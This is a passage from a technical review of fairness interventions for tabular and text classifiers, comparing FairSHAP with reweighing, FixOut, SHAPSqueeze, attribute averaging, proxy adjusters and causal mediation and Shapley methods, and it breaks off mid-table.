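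The first variant also gives a measure of noise. On German Credit, its random edits reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.129 to 0.097, more than *FairSHAP* did. There is no reason to expect random edits to make a classifier fairer, so a change of 0.03 in that column means very little.

Matched people agree on most of their encoded columns, so many of the ablation's randomly chosen replacements would copy in a value that was already there. If those counted as edits, the second variant made fewer real changes than *FairSHAP*, and the comparison overstates the benefit of using Shapley values. Neither variant tests a method that needs less computation, which is to replace each feature on its own, score the record again and keep the replacements that lower its risk. For a pair that differs in eight features, this means scoring nine records instead of 256, and it measures the effect of an actual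 edit.

### Lower risk without smaller gaps

The experiments compare the approach with two established preprocessing methods. CorrelationRemover, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, adjusts the other features to remove their linear correlation with the protected attribute. Disparate Impact Remover shifts feature values so that the two groups have similar distributions, but keeps people in the same order within each group.

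| Method | COMPAS, sex: risk | COMPAS, sex: parity gap | Adult: risk | Adult: parity gap | Adult: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.0883 | 0.1548 | 0.0315 | 0.1805 | – |
| CorrelationRemover | 0.0082 | 0.1407 | 0.0000 | 0.1824 | 98.87% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 0.1150 | 0.1155 | 0.0499 | 0.1607 | 0.81% |
| *FairSHAP* | 0.0629 | 0.1326 | 0.0273 | 0.1558 | 0.12% |

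CorrelationRemover reduced discriminative risk on Adult to zero but left the demographic parity gap unchanged. This is consistent with the bound linking the two measures, which includes the difference between the groups' other features. Removing a linear correlation makes the groups' feature averages equal, but a tree-based classifier can still use group differences in a feature's spread or in combinations of features. On German Credit, the parity gap rose from 0.051 to 0.084.

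A developer could reduce the risk to zero by deleting the sex column, so *FairSHAP*'s risk of 0.0273 on Adult is not an achievement by itself. The smaller group gaps are a better argument for using it on that dataset.

On COMPAS, Disparate Impact Remover raised the discriminative risk but lowered the parity gap further than *FairSHAP* did. The risk probably rose because the classifier relies more on the sex column once the other features reveal less about sex. With race as the protected attribute, Disparate Impact Remover again left the smaller parity gap (0.166 against 0.186 for *FairSHAP*), and its equal opportunity gaps were slightly lower in both versions of COMPAS. Bian's conclusion that Disparate Impact Remover is generally inferior therefore doesn't hold for the group gaps on COMPAS, although the differences are within the variation between folds.

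*FairSHAP* has a practical advantage over both rivals, which must also transform the records of future applicants. The advantage is limited, though, because the retrained classifier still needs each applicant's sex as an input.

CorrelationRemover may also change more than fairness requires. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) proves that no function of the features, and so no prediction, can be more strongly correlated with the protected attribute than the features themselves are. Making all the features independent of sex therefore makes the predictions independent of it too, but it may destroy information that a fair classifier could have used.

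### Other classifiers

The next table compares Bian's results for the support vector machine (SVM) and TabPFN with those for XGBoost. Each cell gives the value before and after the repair, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Discriminative risk | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | XGBoost | 66.5 → 66.3 | 0.0785 → 0.0243 | 0.0512 → 0.0301 |
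| | SVM | 71.7 → 71.0 | 0.0368 → 0.0306 | 0.0374 → 0.0335 |
| | TabPFN | 71.7 → 71.3 | 0.0354 → 0.0220 | 0.0609 → 0.0477 |
| COMPAS | XGBoost | 67.0 → 66.1 | 0.0883 → 0.0629 | 0.1548 → 0.1326 |
| | SVM | 67.6 → 67.4 | 0.0284 → 0.0263 | 0.1688 → 0.1542 |
| | TabPFN | 68.8 → 68.4 | 0.0548 → 0.0465 | 0.1981 → 0.1614 |

Both measures fell every time, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. The equal opportunity gap shrank in every case except the SVM on German Credit, where it rose from 0.093 to 0.114. But the reductions in discriminative risk were much smaller than the headline result, between 7% and 38% for the two new classifiers.

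The headline result, the 69% reduction on German Credit, comes from a poor classifier. The dataset has 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025, *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*). Calling every applicant a good risk would be right 70% of the time, but XGBoost with its default settings was right only 66.5% of the time. Replacing it with either of the other classifiers, without any repair, removes more than half of the discriminative risk and raises accuracy by five percentage points.

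On COMPAS, the unrepaired SVM is more accurate than the repaired XGBoost classifier and has less than half the discriminative risk, but it has a larger parity gap. A developer should probably try a better-suited classifier before editing any data, and then check both discriminative risk and the parity gap.

These tests don't show whether edited data remain useful when someone else trains a different classifier on them because, for each row, the Shapley values came from the same type of classifier that was later retrained. Records edited to suit XGBoost might not make an SVM's predictions much fairer. Sohn and colleagues study the case where an organisation passes on preprocessed data and the recipients choose their own models. They point out that earlier methods tailored to a prediction task offer no fairness guarantee in this case.

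Another approach is to build fairness into the pretraining of a model like TabPFN. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model improved demographic parity by 49.5% relative to TabPFN v2.5, averaged over twelve tasks, but its accuracy was 5.2% lower. *FairSHAP* reduced TabPFN's parity gap by about 20% on its two datasets and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The tasks differ too much to say which method has the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

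### Missing comparisons

The most important absentee among the rivals is reweighing, a simple method that changes no values at all. It gives each training record a weight that depends on the person's group a and label y:

W(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(y) / P(A = a, y)

This makes group and label independent in the weighted data. It would help in the retraining example from the previous section, where *FairSHAP*'s edits left 100 women, 52 of whom had repaid, and 100 men, 70 of whom had repaid, with sex the only feature that differed between them. Women who repaid get a weight of 1.17 and women who defaulted get 0.81. Men who repaid get 0.87 and men who defaulted get 1.30. The weighted repayment rate is then 61% for both sexes. A classifier trained on these records would give everybody a score of 0.61 and approve everybody at a cut-off of 0.6, instead of rejecting every woman.

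Bian objects that reweighting can substantially reduce the effective sample size. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a record's weight and the sums run over all records. In the example, the effective sample falls from 200 to 193. On Adult the loss would be about 7%, given the rates of high income that Oldfield and colleagues report for men and women. Neither loss seems serious, though the objection would be stronger for a small group with very few favourable labels.

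Recent benchmarks make reweighing look like a strong competitor. Oldfield and colleagues found that it reduced the difference between the groups' rates of favourable labels to zero on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Disparate Impact Remover left the difference unchanged, but only because it edits features, which cannot affect a measure based on labels. *FairSHAP* would leave it unchanged for the same reason. Better evidence comes from a logistic regression that Oldfield and colleagues trained on Adult. Reweighing kept the demographic parity gap closer to zero over a wide range of cut-offs, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on favourable and unfavourable cases) stayed about the same. *FairSHAP*'s results give only one figure for each group gap, so they don't show how much the gap depends on the cut-off.

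Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, compared eight methods with XGBoost, using 20 random seeds on four datasets that include Adult and COMPAS. Reweighing was the most stable of the three preprocessing methods. Disparate Impact Remover had little effect, partly, they suggest, because their data preparation didn't meet its assumptions. This may explain why it did better in Bian's experiment on COMPAS. Two methods that adjust the finished classifier's predictions gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. The main results are for classifiers trained on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect privacy, so they may not apply to ordinary data.

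Correlation Tuning, a newer preprocessing method that Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, changes the protected attribute itself, which *FairSHAP* cannot do. In its simplest form, it randomly picks members of the favoured group who have a favourable label and records them as members of the other group, until group and label are uncorrelated. In the retraining example, 23 of the 70 men who repaid would be recorded as women. Xiao and colleagues report that, on average, the method reduced the demographic parity gap by 46.9% and the equal opportunity gap by 51.0% over ten tasks and six kinds of model.

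Six test cases are too few to rank methods. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, training 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and a large share of the changes in fairness and accuracy were 0.01 or less, which they regard as ineffective. By that standard, *FairSHAP* was ineffective at changing the demographic parity gap in Census Income KDD and Default Credit. How well the other features predict the protected attribute strongly influenced every method's results, so a developer can measure this before expecting *FairSHAP*'s published results to carry over. Simson and colleagues also criticise the field's reliance on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of *FairSHAP*'s five datasets, because their problems include contrived prediction tasks, noisy data and serious coding mistakes.

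Bian presented *FairSHAP* at a conference in May 2026 and has released the code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. The similarly named FairShap, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2024) describe in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by Means of Instance-Level Data Re-weighting*, is a different method. It uses Shapley values to weight whole training records, not to edit features, so its results are not evidence about *FairSHAP*.

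## Other ways to neutralise a flagged feature

*FairSHAP* edits the training records. Other methods remove the flagged feature or discourage the classifier from relying on it during training. Some keep the trained classifier as it is and change its scores.

### Dropping features

The simplest option is to delete the feature and retrain, but this also removes any legitimate information the feature carried, and the loss may fall mainly on one group. In *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on a disease-prediction task with 3,772 thyroid records. They removed important features that correlated strongly with sex or age, hoping that the classifier would then work equally well for every group.

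When Yuan and colleagues removed the features related to sex, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.964 to 0.953 for women but stayed at 0.982 for men. For age, they also measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It fell from 0.996 to 0.990 for patients aged up to 40 and from 0.999 to 0.998 for those over 70. These differences are tiny, and they warn that some of their results may not be statistically significant. But it is plausible that removing these features harms predictions more for one sex, because a feature that correlates with sex can also carry medical information that matters more for that sex.

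FixOut tries to keep more of the information. Alves, Bernier and colleagues (2021), in *Making ML fairer through explanations, feature dropout, and aggregation*, first rank the features by their overall contributions, using SHAP or a similar method. If at least two sensitive features are near the top, they train one classifier without each of them and one more without any of them, and average the predictions. In the SHAP version the weights are

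classifier without feature t: cₜ / (1 + Σc)

classifier without any of them: 1 / (1 + Σc)

where cₜ is the feature's normalised contribution and Σc is the sum over the sensitive features near the top.

On German Credit, SHAP put sex (combined with marital status) and having a telephone among the top ten features. The original random forest was right 75.3% of the time. Dropping both features reduced this to 74.6%, while the FixOut average reached 76.0% and neither feature remained in the top ten. But with 300 test applicants, these results differ by at most four correct predictions (226, 224 and 228). Over repeated runs, the random forest's average accuracy was 76.5% before FixOut and 76.6% after, so FixOut does not appear to reduce accuracy on this dataset.

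FixOut dilutes the influence of a sensitive feature without removing it. Suppose sex has a contribution of 0.3 and telephone 0.1. The classifier that drops only telephone still uses sex, and it has a weight of 0.1/1.4, or 7%. With the equal weights that Alves and colleagues use in another version, its weight would be a third. FixOut also does not correct a classifier that relies on only one sensitive feature, however heavily. It suits cases where several features are somewhat suspect and none is forbidden, so a lender that must not use sex at all should not use it.

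### Penalising attributions during training

A developer can instead keep the features and add a penalty to the training objective. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020), by Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou of the credit-reference company Experian, describes an early example called SHAPSqueeze. The method is based on a hypothetical outside auditor who sees a classifier's scores and fits a simple model to find out whether sex explains them. SHAPSqueeze runs this audit at every step of training.

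The auditor's model is a straight line, score = α + βz, where z is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the other. Its SHAP value for person i is

φᵢ = β(zᵢ − average of z)

and the training objective becomes

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × C × Σ φᵢ²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the constant C puts the two parts on a similar scale.

Because z has only two values, β is the difference between the groups' average scores. In the loan example with 100 men and 100 women, β is 0.685 − 0.52 = 0.165, so every man's SHAP value is +0.0825 and every woman's is −0.0825. The penalty disappears only when the averages are equal. β is 0.045 even under the sex-blind formula, so SHAPSqueeze would still penalise the classifier although the classifier doesn't use sex. This version is therefore a reasonable choice against disparate impact, but it doesn't single out disparate treatment. Hickey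 and colleagues allow for more elaborate auditors that also take other features as input, which could come closer to singling it out.

On synthetic data, raising λ from 0 to 0.9 lowered β from 0.404 to 0.142 and cut the demographic parity gap by about 0.35, while accuracy and AUC each fell by 0.04. The result on Adult needs more caution, because gaps in approval rates shrink when a classifier approves very few people. At λ = 0.9, accuracy was 0.80 and precision had risen from 0.76 to 0.98. Since about 24% of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, these figures imply that the classifier identified only about one in six of the high earners.

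The opposite happened on a commercial credit dataset where the protected attribute was being over 50. At λ = 0.9, every applicant scored above the cut-off of 0.85, so the lender would have approved everyone and both group gaps were zero. A weaker penalty, λ = 0.7, gave a demographic parity gap of 0.035 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.013, but lowered AUC by 0.06 and precision by about 0.1. Anyone who uses such a penalty should check the approval rates as well as the gap between them.

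A more recent penalty looks for biases that offset each other. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, classify medical images with a neural network that turns each image into a list of D numbers and then adds them up with fixed weights. The contribution of number k to the score is its value times its weight. For each group and each true outcome, let Δₖ be the group's average contribution minus the average for everyone with that outcome. Then

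output gap = |Σ Δₖ|

attribution gap = Σ |Δₖ|

If one number raises women's average score by 0.30 and another lowers it by 0.28, the output gap is only 0.02 but the attribution gap is 0.58. A penalty on the output gap alone would hardly react. The joint objective is

prediction error + λ₁ × output gap + λ₂ × attribution gap / D

with both gaps averaged over the groups and outcomes. The Δₖ are the same as they would be with Shapley values, because in a weighted sum the two kinds of attribution differ only by a constant, which cancels. But they describe the network's internal numbers, not pixels or anything with a name, so they can't tell a doctor which part of an image the groups differ on.

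Özbulak and colleagues added the attribution penalty to three existing output penalties and measured equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. These are the results for the first of the three:

| Data | Penalty | Equalised odds difference (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | output only | 5.52 | 82.34 | 0.427 |
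| | joint | 4.20 | 82.20 | 0.178 |
| Glaucoma, race | output only | 8.30 | 77.13 | 0.298 |
| | joint | 6.09 | 77.51 | 0.054 |

The equalised odds difference fell in all six comparisons, by between 9% and 39%. However, the comparison favours the joint penalty, because the table shows the best setting on the test data, and each joint method had 25 settings (one for every pair of penalty strengths) while each output-only method had five. With five times as many attempts, a method would probably look better even if the extra penalty did nothing. The drop in the attribution gap is too large for the extra attempts to explain, but the joint method directly minimises that gap.

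### Cancelling the attribute's influence after training

Dropping sex before training lets the classifier shift weight to features that correlate with it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show this with an interest rate that depends on salary and, unlawfully, on race:

rate = base − salary − race

Here each variable is a number centred on zero, and white applicants have the positive values for race. Postcode plays no part in the rate, but it has a correlation of r with race. A model trained without race learns

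rate = base − salary − r × postcode

so applicants from the wrong neighbourhoods pay more. Their remedy is to train with the protected attribute and then average it out:

new score = Σ P(A = a) × f(x, a)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(A = a) is each group's share of the population. Everyone gets the same mixture regardless of their group, so the discriminative risk is zero, and the weight on postcode stays at zero.

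The loan formula shows how much the choice matters. Consider an applicant with a high income, an employment gap and part-time work, in the pool where 40 women and 10 men have both a gap and part-time work:

| Treatment of sex | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Sex dropped, classifier refitted to the old scores | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Average over both sexes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
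| Everyone scored as a man | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The refitted classifier gives 0.31 because it learns the average score of the applicants with this record, 80% of whom are women. The mixture uses the overall share of women, 50%, so the record no longer works as a stand-in for sex. But the mixture applies half of the women-only deduction to everyone, and at a cut-off of 0.5 the lender would still reject all 50 of these applicants, leaving 90 men and 60 women approved. If everyone were scored as a man, the lender would approve all 50.

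Grabowicz and colleagues object that picking one group as the reference is arbitrary, and show that in linear models the mixture is at least as accurate. But they measure accuracy against the original decisions. If those decisions discriminated against women, fitting them more closely is not obviously an advantage. Where the unfairness is clearly a deduction for women, I would score everyone as a man.

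In their tests of logistic regression on COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, the mixture kept the influence of the two features most correlated with the protected attribute close to its original level. Most competing methods achieved smaller demographic parity gaps, but they used the protected attribute or changed the influence of those features, and their accuracy was significantly lower. The mixture suits a developer who wants to end disparate treatment and considers the other features legitimate. It also takes little computation, because it scores each applicant once per group and doesn't require Shapley values.

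Averaging out a protected attribute such as race in the final model can't repair a feature that is itself the product of discrimination. If employers paid some loan applicants less because of their race, using salary to set interest rates carries that discrimination into the rates. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest first modelling salary from job skills and race, averaging out race in that model, and then using the corrected salary to set the rate.

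Shapley values can also be used more directly, to choose which finished predictions to change. Some repairs equalise error rates by picking random members of the favoured group and replacing their scores with the group's base rate. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, would instead pick the people whose protected attribute raised their scores most. In their example, two people both score 0.9, but race contributes 0.3 to one score and 0.1 to the other, so the method would lower the first person's score. This is less arbitrary than choosing at random, but the two women in the loan example had the same Shapley value for sex even though sex had lowered one woman's score by 0.30 and the other's not at all. Switching each person's recorded group and scoring them again would be a better way to choose.

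### Learning a correction

Sometimes the developer can't retrain the classifier, perhaps because another company owns it and only returns scores. Begley and colleagues leave such a classifier unchanged and train a second, smaller model to correct it:

corrected log-odds = original log-odds + δ(x)

The correction δ is trained with an existing fairness method, such as one that penalises the corrected score whenever an adversarial model can predict a person's group from it. The correction can take the protected attribute as an input but doesn't have to.

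Applying the correction to the log-odds keeps the corrected score between 0 and 1. The change in the score is a function with its own Shapley values. Shapley values are additive, so a feature's Shapley value in the corrected classifier is the sum of its Shapley values in the original classifier and in the correction. This lets a developer see how the correction changed each feature's contribution.

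On Adult, this view shows that sex and household role almost exactly offset the unfairness from marital status and the other features in the corrected classifier. The groups' average scores became nearly equal because the correction treated men and women differently, which reduces one kind of unfairness by adding another. In the loan formula, a correction that adds back exactly what women lose, (1 − A)(0.1G + 0.05P + 0.15GP), also requires knowing each applicant's sex.

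The correction performed about as well as a new classifier. With the demographic parity gap limited to 0.02 on Adult, the best accuracy was 83.35% for a correction and 83.29% for a classifier trained from scratch with the same method. The correction's main advantage was stability. With the equalised odds difference limited to 0.01, the adversarial method just described reached 83.53% accuracy when correcting an existing classifier. When it trained a classifier from scratch, the classifier gave everyone the same prediction and was 75.43% accurate. These are the best results observed on the test data, so a developer should expect somewhat lower accuracy in practice.

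### Making a proxy less revealing

The newest alternative, from Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), changes the proxy itself. It first tests whether some values of a feature reveal who belongs to a group. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test divides the feature's values into regions, for example tenths of the data, and finds the region with the highest share of group members. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

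T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence required, known as a Bayes factor. With B = 19 the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population, 0.83 for a group of 20% and 0.37 for a group of 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would demand far stronger evidence for the smallest group, with a Bayes factor of about 614.

In the loan example, women are half of the applicants and 80% of those with an employment gap. That corresponds to B = 4, so an employment gap would be a proxy for being a woman at B = 3 but not at B = 19. The developer has to choose B, and Sharma suggests looking at features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores.

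Searching for the most revealing region detects proxies that averages miss. In one simulation, group members were concentrated in one part of a feature's range. The highest share in any region was 0.86, but the correlation between the feature and group membership was only 0.02. A maximum over many regions can be high by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing T with a lower confidence limit.

Lenders often don't know an applicant's race and estimate it from surname and address, and this makes proxies look weaker. Suppose a group makes up half the population, so the threshold at B = 19 is 0.95, and the estimated probability of belonging to the group is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where the true share is 0.95 would then appear to have a share of only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the test would miss the proxy. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but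 this doesn't work for a feature like postcode if the estimate of race uses it.

If a feature fails the test, a second model adjusts it. The adjuster g looks at a person's other features and returns a correction:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

Training minimises

M² + λ × average of g²

where M is a smooth version of the highest share. The exact share jumps whenever a record crosses a boundary between regions, so the smooth version spreads each record over nearby regions, and training can then follow the slope. The second term keeps the corrections small. Training the adjuster requires group membership, but using it does not.

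Sharma tried this on Californian census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", which covers 11.7% of the people in the data but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. With B = 3 the threshold is 0.28. The last column gives the AUC gained by including the feature instead of deleting it.

| Version of education | Highest share of the group | Implied B | Gain in AUC |
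|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 3.16 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 2.40 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 1.45 | 0.0079 |
| Random noise, moderate | 0.256 | 2.61 | 0.0011 |
| Random noise, strong | 0.195 | 1.83 | −0.0003 |

At λ = 0.05, the adjusted feature keeps 77% of the original's predictive value while revealing much less about race. Adding enough random noise to hide race equally well removes nearly all of that value.

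This adjustment is less effective than it looks, because the final classifier also receives the other features, which determine the correction. A flexible classifier can therefore learn g, subtract it and recover the original education level. The adjustment hides the proxy from a test applied to one feature at a time, but it removes no information from the data as a whole. Adding noise does remove information, which helps to explain why it reduces accuracy so much more. Sharma accepts that several features can each pass the test and still reveal group membership together, and leaves that problem to checks for disparate impact.

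The test seems more useful than the adjuster. It is easy to compute, treats small groups consistently and identifies the revealing values. On Adult, for example, it flags "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. Before using the adjuster, a lender should at least try to predict the original feature from all the classifier's inputs.

### Editing text

A text classifier can rely on words that refer to religion or sex, even though it has no column for either. For example, a toxicity filter may learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse because the word often appears in abusive posts. NLPGuard, which Greco, Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, finds the words that most influence a classifier's predictions and uses a language model to pick out those that refer to protected groups. It then removes or replaces these words in the training texts, and the developer retrains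 the classifier. In their tests, up to 23% of the most predictive words referred to protected attributes. NLPGuard reduced the classifiers' reliance on such words by up to 79% and slightly improved accuracy.

This works best when the problem is a list of recognisable words. It can't do much about style. Sharma cites research in which language models made worse decisions about speakers of African American English based on their dialect alone. Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate the writer's group from each text, and rewriting the text if it reveals too much. Nobody has yet thoroughly tested whether such rewriting preserves the meaning.

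### Comparing the methods

The table also includes FairShap, the reweighting method whose name differs from *FairSHAP* only in capitalisation. It weights each training record according to how much the record contributes to a classifier's fairness or accuracy on a separate reference dataset. It is a better choice than *FairSHAP* if the developer must not falsify anyone's record and has a trustworthy reference dataset.

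| Method | What it alters | Protected attribute needed at prediction time? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the feature | The classifier's inputs | No | Loses useful information, and other proxies may take over |
| FixOut | One classifier becomes an average of several | Yes, if it is one of the dropped features | Some reliance on sensitive features remains |
| SHAPSqueeze | The training objective | No | Lower accuracy, and possibly extreme approval rates |
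| Joint output and attribution penalty | The training objective of a neural network | No | Two penalties to tune, and an exact link to the output only if the last layer is linear |
| Averaging over the protected attribute | The finished classifier's scores | No | Charges part of one group's penalty to everyone |
| Choosing predictions by SHAP value | Some people's predictions | Yes | May choose the wrong people when features interact |
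| Learned correction | The scores, through a second model | Optional | May offset one bias with another |
| Feature adjuster | The proxy's values, in training and in use | No | The classifier may be able to undo it |
| NLPGuard | Words in the training texts | No | Misses dialect and other indirect signals |
| FairShap | The weights of the training records | Only if the classifier uses it as an input | Needs a trustworthy reference dataset |

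## Proxies and causal paths that attributions miss

Begley and colleagues retrained their Adult classifier with a penalty that removed all dependence on sex, but its predictions changed for fewer than 2% of the people in the test data. The demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the classifier relied on marital status and household role instead.

The Shapley values were correct both before and after retraining, since they described how each classifier used its inputs. They couldn't show how the next classifier would use its inputs, because that depends on how well the other features predict sex. They predict it well in Adult, where Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier that guessed people's sex from the other features with an AUC of 0.93.

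A large share is therefore poor evidence that changing a feature will help, and poor evidence about causes. Marital status may have a large share because it stands in for sex or because it is related to income independently of sex, and its Shapley value can be the same in both cases. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the first case proxy leakage. Telling the two apart requires assumptions about how the features got their values.

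### Direct and mediated effects

A causal diagram makes such assumptions explicit with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the loan example, one arrow might run from sex to employment history, perhaps because women more often stop work to care for children. A second might run from employment history to the score, and a third directly from sex to the score.

The direct effect of sex is the part that travels along the third arrow. The mediated effect travels through employment history, which is called a mediator. Write Y(a, M(b)) for the score of an applicant whom the lender treats as sex a, but who has the employment history that he or she would have had as sex b. With 0 for men and 1 for women in this formula,

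direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

mediated effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

and the two add up to the total effect of sex on the score.

Among the same 200 high-income applicants, 40 women and 10 men have an employment gap and part-time work. This example assumes that sex is the only reason for that difference. The women's average score is 0.52, which is 0.165 lower than the men's average of 0.685. If the women had the men's employment histories, only ten of them would have a gap and part-time work, and their average would be 0.655. The direct effect of sex is therefore 0.655 − 0.685 = −0.03.

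One can also do the calculation the other way round, giving the men the women's histories. The results are very different:

| Employment histories used for the direct effect | Direct | Mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The men's | −0.030 | −0.135 | −0.165 |
| The women's | −0.120 | −0.045 | −0.165 |

The women-only deduction looks small when few women have an employment gap or part-time work. The second row is closer to what a woman in this pool would want to know, because it measures what these women actually lose by being women. Neither direct effect equals the Shapley value of −0.0645 for sex.

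Discriminative risk is also based on a direct effect, so *FairSHAP* cannot detect the mediated effect of −0.045 that remains under the sex-blind formula.

### Mortgage denials in New York

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) tried to separate the two effects in real lending data. The study uses 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 6,744 from Black applicants and the rest from white applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points. The total effect, estimated from a random sample of 30,000 of the applications, is slightly larger, at 7.9 points.

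The mediators are four financial features. On average, Black applicants had lower incomes ($144,000 compared with $205,000), higher debts relative to income, larger loans relative to the value of the home, and slightly lower credit scores.

| Path from race to denial | Estimate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Through all four financial features | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
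| – debt relative to income | 2.4 | |
| – credit score | 1.6 | |
| – income | 1.4 | |
| – loan relative to home value | 0.7 | |

Rajamanickam then trained a classifier to predict the denials and computed its SHAP values, which assigned 0.8 points to race. SHAP attributes to debt and income whatever they contribute to the prediction, without tracing any of it back to race. That is a good explanation for why the 6.1 points don't appear under race, but not for why SHAP's figure is also below the direct effect of 1.9, though Rajamanickam uses it for both. The second difference may only be noise, since 0.8 lies well inside the confidence interval for the direct effect.

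The estimates rest on the strong assumption that, among applicants from neighbourhoods with similar incomes and minority shares, no unmeasured factor is linked both to race and to either the applicants' finances or denial. The study also treats neighbourhood as background rather than as a consequence of race. Rajamanickam accepts that this is doubtful and that counting neighbourhood as a mediator would increase the mediated share of the gap.

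The proof doesn't support Rajamanickam's claim that the method allows for hidden causes that affect both finances and denials. One step takes the denial rate that people would have if somebody gave them a certain financial profile, and replaces it with the denial rate of people who actually have that profile. The two rates can differ if, for example, disinvestment in a neighbourhood reduces people's savings and the appraised value of the homes they want to buy.

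There are other reasons for caution:

- The credit scores are partly guesswork. For denied applicants, Rajamanickam inferred them from the lender's stated reason for the denial, which exists only because the lender denied the loan. Part of the apparent path from credit score to denial may therefore run backwards.
- Rajamanickam calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. A direct effect is the difference between two denial rates, and the proof argues only that the estimate of the first is too low. The same argument applies to the second, so the difference could be wrong in either direction.
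- The direct effect uses the white applicants' finances, like the first row of the loan table. If lenders discriminate mainly against Black applicants with weak finances, 1.9 points understates what the actual Black applicants faced.
- An unmeasured factor associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 could explain away the direct effect. Rajamanickam regards values well above 2 as a sign of robustness.

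This is a single-author working paper, and its sample isn't limited to decisions made by software. Its figures usefully illustrate how much of a gap can pass through mediators, but they are much weaker evidence that the direct share is 1.9 points rather than, say, zero or four.

### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Some researchers keep the Shapley formula and add causal knowledge to it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do this through the value function:

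v(S) = E[f(X) | do(features in S = this person's values)]

The "do" means that somebody sets these features by intervention, and that any features they influence change accordingly. With marginal substitution, the distribution of the remaining features stays the same. Conditional substitution adjusts it for every statistical dependence, so learning an effect also changes what one expects of its cause.

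For the sex-blind loan formula, conditional substitution gave every woman −0.01125 for her sex, whatever the reason for the correlation between sex and employment history. If sex influences employment history, the causal value is also −0.01125, and all of it is a mediated effect. But if the correlation exists only because the lender advertised to women who were returning to work, changing an applicant's sex would not change their employment history, so the causal value is zero, even though the applicants' data are identical in both cases.

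Asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) change the averaging instead. They drop the symmetry axiom and use only those orders in which causes come before their effects. If sex comes before employment history, sex gets the full −0.0225 difference between the women's average and the overall average, rather than half of it.

Frye and colleagues computed asymmetric Shapley values on the Census Income data, putting age, sex, native country and race before all the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, household role, occupation and working hours. These values divide up the classifier's accuracy, so they show that sex predicts income through these features, but not that the classifier treats women unfairly.

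Frye and colleagues used the reverse order for a different purpose. In a simulated university, they put department before sex, so that the value of sex measured only what it added once the department was known. In the first version, men and women tended to apply to different departments, one of which was more competitive, and 62% of men but only 38% of women got in. The value of sex was practically zero. In the second version, men were also more likely to get a referral that the data did not record. The admission rates were similar, at 64% and 36%, but the value of sex was clearly positive.

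Both methods need someone to supply causal information. A full causal diagram is rarely available, so Frye and colleagues ask only for a partial order of causes. Heskes and colleagues also need to know whether features with no known order share a hidden cause or influence each other. Asymmetric values are particularly sensitive to mistakes in this information. Heskes and colleagues describe a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a value of 1/4. Declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the values to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) identifies several other cases in which asymmetric values are counter-intuitive and arguably wrong.

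Software can try to learn the diagram from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which looks for features that become independent once others are known. But Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied three such methods to Adult and got three different diagrams:

| Method | Paths to income |
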